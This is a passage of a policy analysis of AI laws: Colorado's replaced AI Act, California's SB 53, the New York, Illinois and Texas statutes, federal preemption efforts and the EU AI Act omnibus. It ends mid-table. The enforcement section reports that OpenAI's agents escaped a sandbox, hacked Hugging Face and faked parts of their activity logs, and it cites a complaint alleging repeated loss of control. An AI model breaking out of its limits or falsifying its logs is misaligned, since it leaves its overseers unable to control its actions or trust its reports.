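A law is harder to end than a voluntary promise, but it protects nobody until it applies, and lawmakers can change it before then. Colorado lawmakers postponed the state's 2024 AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, and then replaced it 47 days before its duties were due to begin.

### A law signed with reservations

Colorado's legislature passed the act in four weeks. Sponsors introduced it on 10 April 2024, and both chambers had approved it by 8 May, the last day of the session. The Senate voted 23 to 11 and the House 41 to 22, according to the Colorado General Assembly. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, called the lawmaking "rushed" and complained that the industry had had little chance to test the bill, according to The Colorado Sun (2024).

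Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI bill, SB24-205, "with reservations" on 17 May 2024. He asked industry leaders and others to fine-tune it before it applied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). In a letter, he also urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it, Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* reported. A week later, in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024), a group of business associations told him that they shared his concerns and that lawmakers had not addressed most of the associations' own.

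In June, within a month of signing the law, Governor Polis publicly promised to revise it, as did Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would enforce it, and Senator Robert Rodriguez, its main sponsor. Companies would not have to comply for another nineteen months.

### The special session

Lawmakers considered changes in the 2025 regular session but couldn't agree on any. In August Polis called a special session, mainly to deal with budget shortfalls, and put the AI act on the agenda too. He was worried about what it would cost the state, local governments and businesses, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025).

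Lawmakers introduced four rival bills, and more than 150 lobbyists took part, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. One bill would have repealed the act, and Rodriguez's would have replaced it with a law centred on transparency. Lawmakers again failed to agree, so they reduced Rodriguez's bill to a delay of the existing act. The House first voted to delay it until 1 October 2026, then accepted 30 June by 48 votes to 14, as Privacy World's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025) reported.

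The 149-day postponement gave lawmakers the whole 2026 session to change the act before anyone had to obey it. Colorado's regular session starts in January and lasts 120 days, according to The Colorado Sun (2025), so under the original date of 1 February the duties would have begun a few weeks into the session. Business Law Today argued that the delay was no victory for the technology industry because the act was still standing. That was accurate at the time, but the act lasted less than nine more months.

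### The lawsuit and the judge's order

On 9 April 2026 xAI asked a federal court to block Colorado's AI Act, arguing that it violated rights to free speech, due process and equal protection, as well as the constitutional limit on state laws that burden trade between states. xAI said the act's rules on discrimination would force developers to change their models' outputs to fit viewpoints the state preferred, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, in its first attempt to overturn a state AI law under President Trump's order of December 2025.

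On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado ordered the state not to enforce the act for the time being, at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser. Chung reasoned in the order that a pause would save the parties money, use the court's time well and not harm people outside the case. He didn't discuss whether the act is constitutional. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* (2026) accurately describes the order as "blocking the state" from enforcing the act, but this could wrongly suggest that Chung had found a flaw in the act. MLex's *Colorado AG's agreement to pause enforcement of state AI law* (2026) is closer to what happened, because its headline describes a judge approving the attorney general's agreement.

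The order also covers any law that replaced the act in the same legislative session, so the pause carries over to the new law:

1. Weiser adopts final rules for the new law.
2. xAI has 28 days to ask for a preliminary injunction.
3. The judge rules on the request, with no deadline.
4. Weiser can investigate and punish only violations that happen more than 14 days after the ruling.

If Weiser adopts the rules on 31 December 2026, xAI files on 28 January 2027 and the judge rules on 28 March, Weiser could never act on violations that took place before 12 April. This is because the order protects companies, not only xAI, based on when the violation happened. Unless the court changes the order, nobody will be able to enforce Colorado's new duties when they begin on 1 January.

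### The two laws compared

Lawmakers passed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, in less than two weeks in May 2026, even faster than they had passed the original. Rodriguez was again a lead sponsor. Compliance Hub (2026), a website for corporate compliance staff, gives the votes as 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.

The table compares the text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) with that of its replacement. Both laws deal with AI that affects important decisions about people, such as decisions on jobs, loans, housing and insurance.

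| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and the companies using their systems | None | Dropped |
| Run a risk management program | Companies using AI | None | Dropped |
| Assess a system's impact | Every year, and within 90 days of a major change | None | Dropped |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None | Dropped |
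| Give notice before a decision | Notify the person and describe the system and its purpose | Clear notice, which can be a public posting | Carried over, weakened |
| Explain an unfavourable decision | Main reasons, AI's role, types and sources of data | The decision and AI's role, within 30 days; details of the data on request | Carried over, mostly weakened |
| Let people correct their data | Yes | Yes, on request, but not opinions, predictions or scores | Carried over, clarified |
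| Offer human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable, by a trained person who can overrule the system | Carried over, weakened in one way and strengthened in another |
| Give documents to companies using the system | Include how the developer tested for and reduced discrimination | Cover uses, limits, training data and instructions | Carried over, narrowed |
| Keep records for three years | Impact assessments | Whatever is needed to show compliance | Mostly new |
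| Not use contracts to escape liability for one's own discrimination | None | Such clauses are void | New |

The 2024 act was meant to prevent discrimination, while the 2026 law mostly helps people respond after a decision goes against them. Suppose a hiring program ranks women slightly below equally qualified men. Under the 2024 act, the employer would have had to look for this bias in an impact assessment and check every year that the program wasn't discriminating. Under the 2026 law, a woman the employer rejects will learn that it used the program, and she can correct her data and ask for a person to review the decision. But her data may be accurate, and she can't notice the pattern because she sees only her own result.

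A person could still sue under Colorado's ordinary discrimination law. The Colorado General Assembly wrote into the 2026 law that developers and the companies using their systems can both be liable, and that courts should divide the blame between them. That may help someone who already suspects discrimination, but fewer people will suspect it if companies don't have to check for it.

The change to human review is harder to score, because fewer people may get a review but the reviews should be better. The 2024 act required review where "technically feasible", a demanding standard because a person can check almost any decision. The new law requires it where "commercially reasonable", which lets a company refuse because of the cost. But the 2024 act never defined human review, while under the new law the reviewer must consider the underlying evidence, must not simply accept the system's output,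 and must have the authority to reverse the decision.

Lawmakers also narrowed the law's coverage by leaving legal services off the list of important decisions and exempting most health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law, except when they hire staff. Holland & Knight (2026) describes several such accommodations as missing or underdeveloped in the 2024 act. The 2024 act would have required companies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. The rewrite dropped this duty, but the chatbot safety law that Colorado passed in the same month contains a similar rule.

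Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new law. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026). But lawmakers gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to carry out the law in the first budget year, assuming the department would need less than half of one extra employee.

### Refinement or retreat

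When Colorado lawmakers rewrote the state's 2024 AI act, they removed its central duty, which was to prevent discriminatory outcomes. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is therefore only partly right to present the rewrite as a shift of attention from the technology to its real-world outcomes. A company's fuller duties do now begin when somebody gets an unfavourable decision.

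A better argument for the rewrite is that Colorado may apply it, and a modest law in force protects more people than an ambitious one that legislators keep postponing. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) describes the new law as the result of years of negotiation between people who wanted more consumer protection and people worried about the cost to companies. Whether this argument is right depends on what happens after 1 January.

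Both sides are still pressing their case over Colorado's law. *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) reports that the new law requires the attorney general to write some rules, while the 2024 act only allowed him to. Attorney General Weiser published a draft in August and a revised draft in October. The August draft included standards for when AI "materially influences" a decision and what counts as meaningful human review. The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay urged him to strengthen the rules.

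The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business association, thinks the draft rules go beyond the law. On its behalf, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that companies get at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published, or a grace period or staggered dates. Weiser had so far offered only a statement that he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected, correctly, that this statement wouldn't bind him later, but companies can infer from it that they probably won't be punished for ordinary mistakes at first. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the date the new duties begin, in *A view from DC*.

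### Why the first law didn't last

Industry pressure clearly contributed, as the letters and lobbyists show, but it doesn't fully explain why almost every legislator voted for the rewrite in 2026. Companies had opposed the act from the start, and for two years they couldn't get it repealed or rewritten. Even the special session gave them only a five-month delay.

Lawmakers usually fix unclear wording by clarifying it, but here they removed the main duties altogether. This suggests that much of the disagreement was about whether companies should have these duties, not how to word them. Bad drafting is closer to the reason Polis gave in 2024, though, and a bill that passes in four weeks may well need repairs.

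The federal threat came late. McDermott notes that the rewrite reflects recommendations from a working group Polis convened in autumn 2025, months before the lawsuit. The suit may still have affected the result. xAI attacked the rules against discrimination, and 22 days later lawmakers introduced a bill without them. A state that expected years of litigation against the federal government would have had a reason to give up those rules first. The timing fits both a plan that was already well advanced and a legislature that hurried because of the suit, and both explanations are probably partly true.

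The long gap between signing and application, originally 625 days, made the act vulnerable to all of this. Opponents could use the regular session of 2025, the special session and, after the postponement, the regular session of 2026. Meanwhile, the act had gained no beneficiaries to defend it. This lack of defenders explains the outcome better than the number of people or bodies that could block a change, since two chambers and a governor had to agree to the rewrite and did so in two weeks.

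However, the gap between signing and taking effect probably also helped the act become law. Polis signed it while asking for improvements before it applied, and he might have vetoed an act that took effect immediately. Companies also need some time to comply. Some contested laws may not get signed without a long gap, even though the gap leaves them fragile.

The duties in Colorado's second law begin on 1 January 2027, after a gap of 232 days with no regular legislative session. According to Compliance Hub, the legislature returns ten days later, on 11 January. The state would need another special session to postpone the duties before they begin, which makes the new date less likely to be delayed than either of the old ones. But because of the pause in xAI's case, companies may still face little risk at first from ignoring the law, so some will have less reason to comply and later to defend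 it against repeal.

### Proposals that never became law

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's Senate Bill 1047 on 29 September 2024, after the legislature had passed it. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous.

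Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law kept the earlier bill's published safety plans, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers, but dropped the release ban, the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits. Both use a threshold of 10^26 operations. This suggests that the limit to very large models wasn't his main objection to SB 1047, since he accepted it once the law demanded less of developers.

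Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, C-27. The act would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, but it left the government to define that term later, which drew much of the criticism of the act. The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament's session ended. All unfinished government bills lapsed with the session, including C-27, which had been introduced 935 days earlier. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first minister for AI that May, said the government wouldn't simply bring the act back.

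Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. The new government repeated the promise that July in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for Parliament. Ministers at first planned a short bill but put it off several times, partly to see what the Trump administration would do. By mid-2025 they had still not published a text and were talking about a broader bill in a later session.

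Vetoed, expired and unpublished bills aren't rollbacks, because they never became safeguards. But leaving them out makes legislatures' record look better than it is. A company can announce a promise in an afternoon, and it counts from that day, even if the company drops it a year later. Legislatures discard many of their weakest proposals before they become law, so the laws in the count have already been filtered once.

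### Reading a legislative record

Legislative records are strong evidence of dates and wording. Anyone can compare Colorado's two laws line by line, but the public can't do that with a classified testing framework or a company's internal rules.

Titles and labels are less reliable. Plural Policy's *SB 25B-004* (2025) still lists the bill that postponed the 2024 act under its original title, "Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems", though the final version only changed a date. Someone sorting bills by title would count this rollback as a new protection. Some websites wrongly report that the 2024 act took effect, probably because the legislature's page gives a misleading "effective" date. The Colorado Attorney General's rulemaking page calls the 2024 act by the name of the law that replaced it.

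The records are weakest on why people voted as they did. The 48 representatives who voted for the delay in August 2025 probably included some who wanted to save the act from repeal and others who wanted more time to weaken it. The near-unanimous votes of 2026 could mean lawmakers had found a good compromise, or that supporters of the old act thought the new one was the most they could still get. In Canada, the record shows when the bill died and which committee it was in, but not whether it would have passed if Trudeau had stayed.

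## Statutes that took effect and the federal attempts to override them

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and its duties began 94 days later, on 1 January 2026. Opponents of Colorado's first AI act had longer to change it, with 625 days between signing and application. SB 53 is still in force, although President Trump and his allies in Congress have tried repeatedly to override state AI laws.

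### What California requires

SB 53 covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), these large developers must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it
- publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model
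- send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months
- report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger

Employees who work on these risks can report serious dangers without their employer punishing them. Only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking the main duties. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company in this group.

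Legislators had weakened the bill considerably before they passed it. According to a California Legislature analysis, the late changes included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, removing contractors from the whistleblower protections and keeping assessments of internal use confidential. Legislators also narrowed some categories of incident to cases of actual harm, a change that mattered within a year.

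### Promises that companies can rewrite

Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own safety framework mostly risked embarrassment. Now the attorney general can sue it. But the company still writes the framework and can change it at any time without the state's approval. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but the law sets no standard for the justification.

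If a company's framework promises that outside experts will test every new model before release, the company breaks the law by skipping the tests. But it probably complies if it deletes the promise first, even the day before it releases an untested model, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. Customers would get one earlier clue, because the company must disclose at release how much outside evaluators were involved.

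The earlier example of time inconsistency, in which a fine made the company keep its promise, assumed that the company couldn't change the promise. SB 53 allows changes, so a company that plans to back out of a promise can edit it first and face embarrassment but no fine. The law is better at deterring a company from leaving a promise on its website after it has quietly stopped keeping it.

Eight weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law probably didn't cover the more ambitious voluntary policy that contained the promise, because Anthropic publishes a separate framework to comply with the law. Even if the promise had been in that framework, Anthropic could have removed it by giving its reasons, which it did give.

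SB 53 makes it harder for a large developer to have no framework, hide the one it has, or change it without telling anyone. This is an improvement on the voluntary system, in which OpenAI could leave a narrowed testing promise off its list of changes. But the law does not ensure that any particular safeguard in a framework will last.

The law may also reward vague writing, since it is harder to show that a company has broken a vague promise. In February 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". A court might well hesitate to penalise a company for breaking its own rule when the rule is ambiguous.

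The law is deliberately flexible. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes it as a way to gather evidence while AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Companies design their own precautions and disclose them, and the government checks what they say. A fixed list of tests written in 2025 would probably have needed rewriting by now. The approach depends on the government's checking, but there hasn't been much so far.

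### The first year of enforcement

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but SB 53 didn't require the company to report it to the state. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines that as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

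Snow's reading is probably the natural one, but it can be disputed. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, and some of OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the text excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

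Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The request is partly self-interested, since its definition of a reportable incident was narrow and the company was under investigation. Still, OpenAI asked for more duties under a law that already binds it, which is what one would expect if large companies object less to a statute after they have paid to comply with it.

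California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but not obviously under SB 53. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies, and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These older laws have no threshold of 50 victims, and nuisance law lets a court order a company to remove a danger. The attorney general therefore had good reasons to prefer them, even if he also thought OpenAI had broken SB 53.

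No company is known to have paid a penalty under SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Anyone can check some compliance by reading the published frameworks and model reports, but the incident reports and summaries of internal risks are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services has to start publishing yearly totals in 2027. If the first report lists no incidents, readers won't know whether there were none or whether companies did not report them.

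### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it unless legislators replaced the whole text with California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, compromised by using much of California's text and keeping several parts of the original.

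Hochul signed New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. They then repealed the article they had passed and replaced it with a new one, according to the New York State Senate's text of the act. She signed the new version on 27 March 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027.

New York had dropped the release ban and cut the fines to a tenth, but its law still went further than California's in some ways. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that companies have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and large developers will pay for it. The department can also write detailed rules, which could help the law keep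 up with the technology, although a less enthusiastic department could use the same power to loosen it.

New York's legislature ended its release ban about three months after the governor signed it, before it applied to anyone. Everyone involved had agreed to the change before she signed, so it seems more accurate to treat the December text as an unfinished bill than as a safeguard that failed, though strictly the change counts as another rollback.

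Illinois passed a similar law in 2026, by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law is the first in any state to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year. Most of its duties begin on 1 January 2027, but Latham & Watkins, another law firm, notes that the audits don't start until 2028.

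The audits are probably the most expensive part of the Illinois law, and they have the longest gap, about 18 months. Colorado's experience suggests that if Illinois legislators cut anything, they will cut the audits before 2028.

### Other laws in force

The Take It Down Act is a rare federal statute aimed partly at AI. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including realistic fakes made with AI, without their consent. Online platforms must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it 409 to 2, the Senate unanimously, and Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The criminal ban applied immediately, and platforms had a year to set up their removal systems. Prosecutors announced the first conviction in 2026, after a man in Ohio pleaded guilty.

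This act had defenders from the start, unlike Colorado's. Teenagers whose classmates had made fake nude images of them could describe the harm to Congress, and First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has applied since 1 January 2026. It bans a short list of deliberate abuses, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. An earlier bill resembled Colorado's act and would have placed many more duties on ordinary businesses, but legislators dropped most of these before the final vote. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, so violations fixed in time may never become public. This makes the lack of known penalties hard to interpret. The legislature has also had no regular session in which to weaken the law since it took effect, because it holds them only in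 odd-numbered years. The next begins in January 2027.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to label some AI-generated content and to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care and lending. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

| Law | Became law | Duties begin | Known penalties by December 2026 |
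|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | None |
| Texas, AI governance act | June 2025 | 1 January 2026 | None |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | January 2025 | 22 January 2026 | None, during a grace period for fines |
| Take It Down Act, criminal ban | May 2025 | 19 May 2025 | At least one conviction |
| Take It Down Act, removal duty | May 2025 | 19 May 2026 | None |
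| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025, replaced March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Not yet possible |
| Illinois, AI safety law | July 2026 | 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | Not yet possible |

The Californian, Texan and South Korean laws have each applied for only about eleven months, so their survival is weak evidence that they are durable. Even if each had a 20% chance of repeal in any year, five times the usual rate for American agencies, all three would survive eleven months about 54% of the time, assuming their risks were independent.

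The California and Texas laws also lasted partly because they demand less. Legislators in those states removed the most contested duties before the final vote, while Colorado enacted its duties and removed them later. People who wanted strong protection lost much of it in all three states, so a count of rollbacks overstates how much more reliable California and Texas were than Colorado.

### The moratorium of 2025

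Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call this preemption. It threatens state safeguards more than repeal does, because one federal statute could displace dozens of state laws that state legislatures still support.

House Republicans made the first attempt to override state AI laws in Trump's 2025 budget bill, which would have stopped states from enforcing most of them for ten years without putting federal rules in their place. The House passed the bill 215 to 214. At least one Republican who voted for it, Marjorie Taylor Greene, later said she hadn't known about the moratorium.

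Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions without a real effect on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so states would have to choose between the money and their AI laws. Forty state attorneys general had already written to Congress against the moratorium, and seventeen Republican governors did so in June. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against unauthorised AI copies of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and add exemptions, but she withdrew the next day.

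On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment removing the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against.

Not all 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium wanted states to regulate AI. Cruz himself voted to remove it once it was clear that he would lose, and so did other senators who wanted some form of preemption. Stronger evidence of opposition to the moratorium is that Cruz couldn't assemble 50 votes even for the shorter version, although his party had 53 seats.

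### The defence bill and the December order

In November 2025 House Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption of state AI laws to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump supported them publicly. State officials of both parties objected again, as did Republicans such as Senator Josh Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defence bill wasn't the best place for it, and the final bill left it out.

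Trump then acted alone, signing an order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" on 11 December 2025. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too onerous. States with laws on the list could lose some of their broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

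The order couldn't cancel any state law by itself. Only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress gave it, can preempt state law, and no federal statute gives the president a general power over state AI rules. The privacy group EPIC has made this argument against each federal move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The president can send lawyers to challenge a state law in court, but they have to persuade a judge that it conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law.

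The Justice Department created its AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026. The task force's first known move was to join xAI's suit against Colorado that April. This was a cautious start, because the state's governor already wanted to change the act. DWT had named the California and New York laws as possible prime targets. Those laws mostly require companies to disclose their own plans, so they are harder to attack as discriminatory or as controls on a model's output. California's law, SB 53, remains in force.

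The order may still have been effective as a threat, in Colorado and in other states. A small state that expects years of litigation and the loss of federal money may never pass an AI law, and a count of rollbacks wouldn't include that.

### The drafts of 2026

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, the most serious attempt in Congress to override state AI laws. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

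The headline of GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) is a little misleading, since the article describes the preemption as covering laws related to AI development. By that description, the draft bill threatened SB 53 and its copies in New York and Illinois much more directly than laws on how employers or lenders use AI. Deciding which laws fell into which group would have led to plenty of litigation, because a rule about a hiring program can easily affect how developers have to build it.

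For frontier models, the draft was in some ways stronger than the laws it would have displaced. California requires no audits, and Illinois will require annual audits starting in 2028. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also have written existing federal programs into law. Agencies created by statute tend to last longer, so the draft could have been a valuable trade for people worried about safety.

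Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft's freeze on state laws, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, despite Trahan's name on it. One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The summer's hacking incidents then made it harder to argue that states should stop regulating. News of a Senate draft followed in September, but Congress has passed neither draft.

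### Why preemption keeps failing

Republicans have controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency since January 2025, and Trump wants Congress to preempt state AI laws. But an ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so it needs some Democratic support. Supporters tried to avoid that threshold by attaching preemption to bills that had to pass for other reasons, but party leaders usually won't risk a budget or defence funding for a provision that divides their own party.

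State laws also have unusually well-organised defenders in governors and attorneys general, who know that preemption would take away some of their power. They have staff, they can write to Congress within days, and many belong to the president's party. Their opposition probably explains why federal preemption attempts failed better than public enthusiasm for AI regulation does. But a state law that is well protected from Congress can still be vulnerable to its own legislature, as Colorado's was.

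### The case for one national rule

There is still a good argument for preemption. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so one large state can effectively make rules for the other 49, whose residents had no vote. States are also poorly placed to judge whether a model could help build a biological weapon, because the relevant experts and classified information are mostly federal. A national law would also protect people in states that have passed no laws of their own.

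Companies also worry about cost. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, reports that OpenAI and Meta warned of a patchwork of state rules, and that Anthropic supported SB 53 but would have preferred a consistent federal approach. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who opposed SB 1047, also told Mission Local that federal regulation would be better.

State laws on frontier models so far differ fairly little. New York copied most of California's text, and Illinois built on both. A company that has to report an incident to New York within 72 hours can send the same facts to California that day. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many companies to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, which could give the country a national rule without Congress. The burden would be heavier if twenty states each wrote a different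 audit requirement. Smaller firms face more variation between states in areas such as hiring and chatbots.

California and New York can also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own if it is at least as strict, so Congress could remove much of the duplicate paperwork without forbidding states to act. The case for a national rule is strong, but it doesn't justify suspending state laws before that rule works, as the 2025 moratorium would have done for ten years. The June draft was much better, although its opponents had reason to ask what would happen if federal officials neglected the audits while states were barred from acting.

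As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law preempting state AI rules. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce them. The New York and Illinois laws start to apply two days earlier, on 1 January.

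## The EU AI Act and its simplification

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to begin in stages over the next three years. In July 2026 the EU postponed the most demanding duties, the rules for high-risk systems, six days before the first of them were due to apply.

A system is high-risk under the Act if it has a listed sensitive use, such as hiring or credit, or if it is a safety-relevant part of certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. Its developer must manage its risks, train it on suitable data and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act bans a few other practices outright, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The original timetable was:

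- 2 February 2025: the bans, and a duty to make sure that staff understand the AI they work with
- 2 August 2025: the duties of companies that make general-purpose models
- 2 August 2026: most other rules, including those for listed high-risk uses
- 2 August 2027: the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products

The first two groups of duties already bound companies when the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed changing the Act in November 2025. Model developers had to document their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers whose models could cause large-scale harm also had to assess and reduce severe risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, could cause such harm. However, the Commission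 couldn't fine developers for breaking these duties until 2 August 2026.

### The withdrawn liability directive

The Commission had already abandoned a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in September 2022 to help people sue over harm from AI. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement, and it did so later that year.

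Withdrawing the proposal left a gap, because the AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation, but it wasn't a rollback, since the proposal had never passed. A new Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It makes producers of defective software, including AI, pay for injuries and damaged property without proof of fault, and it covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It doesn't cover discrimination, so it won't help someone rejected by a biased hiring program.

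### From proposal to law

An omnibus is a single law that amends several others. The European Commission has proposed ten omnibus packages since February 2025, according to the Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence*. The Digital Omnibus on AI was part of a wider set of digital measures that the Commission estimated could save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029, in *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025).

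The Commission wanted the date when the high-risk rules started to depend on technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to meet a legal requirement. Authorities presume that a company following an official standard complies with the law. The law firm MoFo explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* that the rules would have applied six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available. For listed uses, they would have applied by 2 December 2027 even without that confirmation. The body writing the standards had indicated that the full set might not be ready before December 2026.

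The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both preferred fixed dates, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For listed uses, they chose the latest date the Commission's plan allowed. Under that plan, if the Commission had confirmed the standards at the end of December 2026, the rules for those uses would have started around the end of June 2027, five months earlier. Companies can plan more easily around a fixed date, but the public lost the chance of an earlier start.

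| Date | Step | Vote, where known |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the omnibus | |
| 13 March 2026 | Council adopts its negotiating position | |
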